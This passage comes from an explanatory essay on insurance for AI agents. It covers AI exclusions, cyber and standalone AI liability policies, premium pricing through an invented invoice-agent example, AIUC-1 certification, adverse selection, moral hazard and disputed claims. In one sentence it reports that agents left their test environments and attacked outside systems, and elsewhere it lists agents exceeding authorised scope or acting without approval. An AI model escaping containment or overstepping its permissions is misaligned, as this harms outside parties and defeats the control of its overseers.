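The simulated underwriter prices each transaction separately, but insurers mostly sell annual policies to businesses. Many of those policies don't mention AI, so it may be unclear whether they cover an agent's mistakes. Lewin-Smith of Testudo, a start-up that sells AI cover, told S&P Global that traditional insurers were "silently covering a risk that they don't really understand".

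Insurers are now securing the right to exclude AI-related claims. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026, and cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers have been able to add a standard generative AI exclusion to general liability policies since January 2026. One insurer's proposed wording would exclude claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation might be enough to remove the cover. Some insurers may never use their exclusions, and AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to do so. But Lucas (2026) warns in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions are spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most customers haven't checked for them.

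Cyber insurers are revising their wording too. In mid-2026, several AI developers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and attacked outside systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that cyber policies usually require a security event such as unauthorised access, which makes such agents awkward to cover. An agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. For example, the invoice agent could pay a bill twice without any intruder or stolen password.

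Most cyber insurers are clarifying how their policies apply to AI instead of excluding it. QBE, for example, still covers conventional cyber incidents that start with AI. But if an agent works as designed and makes a costly decision, some insurers may treat the loss as outside a cyber policy. Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* describes a newer cyber policy for larger firms that explicitly defines how it covers AI-related losses.

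Cowbell has also announced a separate policy for smaller US businesses that use agents, available from January 2027. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the policy applies when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data, produces inaccurate output, fails to stay within established controls or is manipulated by an attacker. It may cover money the business can't recover, investigation costs and claims by others.

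*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes one of Cowbell's scenarios, which closely resembles the invoice example. An accounts-payable agent misreads approval statuses, so it pays some bills twice and pays others for cancelled orders. A supplier then goes into liquidation, and the business can't get all its money back. Brokers will sell the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that state regulators haven't approved its wording or price and that state guarantee funds won't pay if the insurer fails.

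Other specialists include Armilla AI, which arranges AI liability cover backed by insurers such as Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex. CSIS puts the highest limits in this specialist market at $25–50 million per customer. That would be plenty for the invoice company but far too little for a large model developer.

These insurers have little data for setting prices. Xu and colleagues propose pricing from agents' logs and note that no closed claim histories exist yet for AI agents. In a 2025 survey of the Lloyd's market that CSIS quotes, most answers reflected opinions more than data, partly because insurers often don't know how their customers use AI.

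### A policy for the invoice agent

Suppose an insurer offers the invented company a policy that pays the part of each incident's cost above $10,000, up to $1 million. The company pays the first $10,000, which is called the deductible. To keep the calculation simple, assume the company has neither the second check nor the $50,000 cap.

With sigma at 1.5, the insurer should expect to pay out about $64,000 a year. With a 50% loading, the premium is $96,000, which is $32,000 more than the company should expect to get back. In return, the policy cuts the company's average loss in the worst 1% of years from $630,000 to roughly $170,000, not counting the premium. The company can then hold a smaller reserve, which saves it about $23,000 a year at a 5% cost of capital. A company that can easily afford the larger reserve would therefore do slightly better without the policy, but one that would go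 bankrupt from a $600,000 loss should probably buy it.

If sigma is really 2, the expected payout is about $238,000 a year, and the insurer would lose heavily on average by selling the company the same $96,000 policy. One year of incidents isn't enough for either of them to tell whether sigma is 2.

### Certification

An insurer can learn more about an agent by having it tested. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also sells insurance for agents, launched the best-known scheme for this, AIUC-1, in 2025. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Zeltser, describes the scheme's more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions, its yearly audits and its quarterly technical retests.

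According to Schellman, the first accredited auditor, AIUC's staff help the vendor fix any gaps, AIUC tests the agent, and an auditor then reviews the evidence. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* similarly combines adversarial testing with a structured audit. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance backed by the AIUC-1 certificate, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*, which mentions more than 5,000 simulated attacks.

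A test of this size is useful, but even 5,000 independent attacks without a success would support only a claim that fewer than about 0.06% of similar attacks succeed. A certificate also applies only to a particular system. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which product to certify, and with which tools and data. The vendor also chooses its auditor. A certificate for the invoice agent's vendor wouldn't show whether the company's clerk really phones suppliers, so Zeltser's advice to ask which model versions and tools the audit covered is sensible. Asking for the latest quarterly retest is also sensible, especially if the model changes every three months.

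A bigger concern is that AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings that contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed. This is a good answer to the extent that AIUC pays the claims itself. It would be much weaker if other insurers carried most of the risk, as they do when an agency sells policies for them.

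### Hidden information and weaker care

A company usually knows more about its agent than its insurer does. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $40,000 a year to each careful customer and $200,000 to each careless one, but can't tell them apart. If it has equal numbers of both, it has to charge each customer at least $120,000. Many careful companies will find this too expensive and leave, which raises the average payout and the premium for those who stay. Eventually the insurer may have only careless customers. Economists call this process adverse selection.

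The insurer can reduce the problem by inspecting its customers. Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls apply to them. The invoice company could show its logs, its table of permissions and the share of planted errors that its clerk catches. CSIS considers hidden information the most fundamental obstacle to insuring AI, because insurers can't independently check whether the controls that customers describe exist.

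Insurance can also make a company less careful, a problem known as moral hazard. Without insurance, the second check on the riskiest invoices costs $9,600 a year and saves about $59,000. If a policy paid for every loss in full, the check would save the company nothing. With the $10,000 deductible, and assuming the check prevents incidents of typical size, it saves the company about $33,000, so the company has good reason to keep it.

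Even with a deductible, an insured company has almost no reason to keep the $50,000 cap on each loss, because the cap costs $25,000 a year and prevents only the part of a loss that the insurer would have paid. The insurer could make the cap a condition of the policy or offer a discount for keeping it. The cap reduces the insurer's expected payout from $64,000 to $45,000. At a loading of 50%, that would justify cutting the premium by about $28,500, which is more than the cap costs.

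### Disputed claims

An insurer and its customer may disagree about whether a policy applies. If the policy covers an agent that acts "without required approval", the customer has to show that it required approval and that the agent didn't get it. A rule that the clerk never wrote down will be hard to prove.

Suppose the invoice agent prepares a payment of $90,000 to a fraudster, and a tired clerk approves it. The company's AI insurer might refuse the claim because of human error, and its general insurer might refuse it under an exclusion for anything involving AI. The company could then receive nothing from either policy. Before buying, it should describe this case to both insurers and ask them to state in writing whether they would cover the loss.

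The log is the main evidence in such a dispute, which is another reason to have software outside the agent's control write it. Xu and colleagues suggest that where the evidence can only partly confirm a claim, the policy should have a lower payout limit or make the customer share the loss. The deadline for claims also matters, because a 30-day deadline makes the cover useless for a missing payment that the supplier takes 45 days to ask about.

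Hua and colleagues' standard would settle simple cases faster because everyone agrees on the evidence in advance. But they say it is still an open question which failures need a human judge or a court.

### What a premium reveals about trustworthiness

An insurer could learn far more about an agent than any single customer could. If it covered 200 firms like the invented company, they would have about 1,200 incidents every three months, compared with six at one firm. That is enough data to narrow sigma to between about 1.44 and 1.56 before the vendor replaces the model. The firms would have to report small incidents too, since only about one in seven costs more than the deductible. Pooling would not help much with simultaneous losses from a shared fault. Even so, a premium based on these records would be very good evidence about ordinary failures, because the insurer would have many incidents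 to draw on and would lose money if the premium were wrong.

No insurer has such records for agents yet, so premiums today reflect much besides the agent. An insurer that wants to enter the market may charge too little. One that knows nothing about agents may charge a lot to be safe, or refuse to cover any of them, and either response is weak evidence about a particular agent.

A premium can also be low because the policy covers less. Suppose one vendor's agent costs $60,000 a year to insure and another's costs $90,000. If the cheaper policy excludes payments to accounts whose details changed recently, and those payments account for half of that agent's expected loss, the agent with the cheaper policy is probably the riskier one. A buyer has to compare the deductible, the limit, the exclusions and any collateral along with the price.

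Changes in a premium may be more informative than its level. The invoice company could ask one insurer to price the same cover with and without the second check. The insurer's profit margin and how much it wants new business would affect both quotes similarly, so the difference would mostly reflect how much the insurer thinks the check is worth. If the quotes are the same, the insurer probably hasn't looked closely at the controls.

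### Whether compensation makes an agent trustworthy

A promise of compensation makes it less risky to rely on an agent, but it doesn't make the agent behave any better. It also helps only the people who receive the money. If a supplier's bank details leak, the company's insurance may pay for the company's investigation and give the supplier nothing. Hua and colleagues accept that harms such as defamation and loss of privacy have no agreed price.

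People who have to pay for failures try to prevent them. In an interview with Fortune (2025), Kvist, one of AIUC's founders, compares certification to airbags and anti-lock brakes. Drivers pay less for insurance if their cars have them, and he expects vendors of safer agents to get better terms too. There are good precedents for insurers promoting safety. CSIS notes that fire insurers founded the association behind many American fire codes, and that car insurers funded IIHS, whose crash-test ratings have influenced car design for decades.

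Cyber insurance is a closer precedent, and a discouraging one. Schwarcz and Wolff concluded in a 2025 study, summarised by CSIS, that cyber insurers competed mostly on price and breadth of cover. The insurers set shallow security requirements, enforced them inconsistently, and arguably helped to finance criminals by reimbursing ransoms. Agent insurance could easily develop the same problems, because insurers can't reward customers for being careful unless they can tell which ones are.

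The reply also depends on who pays. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, the provider that runs the agent forfeits its own collateral, so it has a direct reason to make the agent more reliable. Under the invoice company's policy, the company pays the premium, which gives it a reason to remove permissions and keep its checks, but it can't retrain the model. The vendor can retrain it, but its contract limits what it owes. The vendor will bear the cost of failures only if customers start to prefer agents that are cheaper to insure.

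Insurance may also lead companies to use agents more. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms over 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. They based the losses on the results of real agents doing office tasks in a sandbox. By the end, 84.38% of firms used AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 74.97% when they couldn't. An average of 1.33 firms went bankrupt when insurance was available, and 4.33 when it wasn't.

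The simulation illustrates how shared premiums could plausibly keep one bad loss from ruining a firm or frightening its neighbours. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in real markets, because it used simulated firms and only three pairs of runs. Yuan and colleagues also held moral hazard and adverse selection constant, so the simulation can't show whether insured firms would become careless. If they did, wider adoption could lead to more failures in total, even with fewer bankruptcies.
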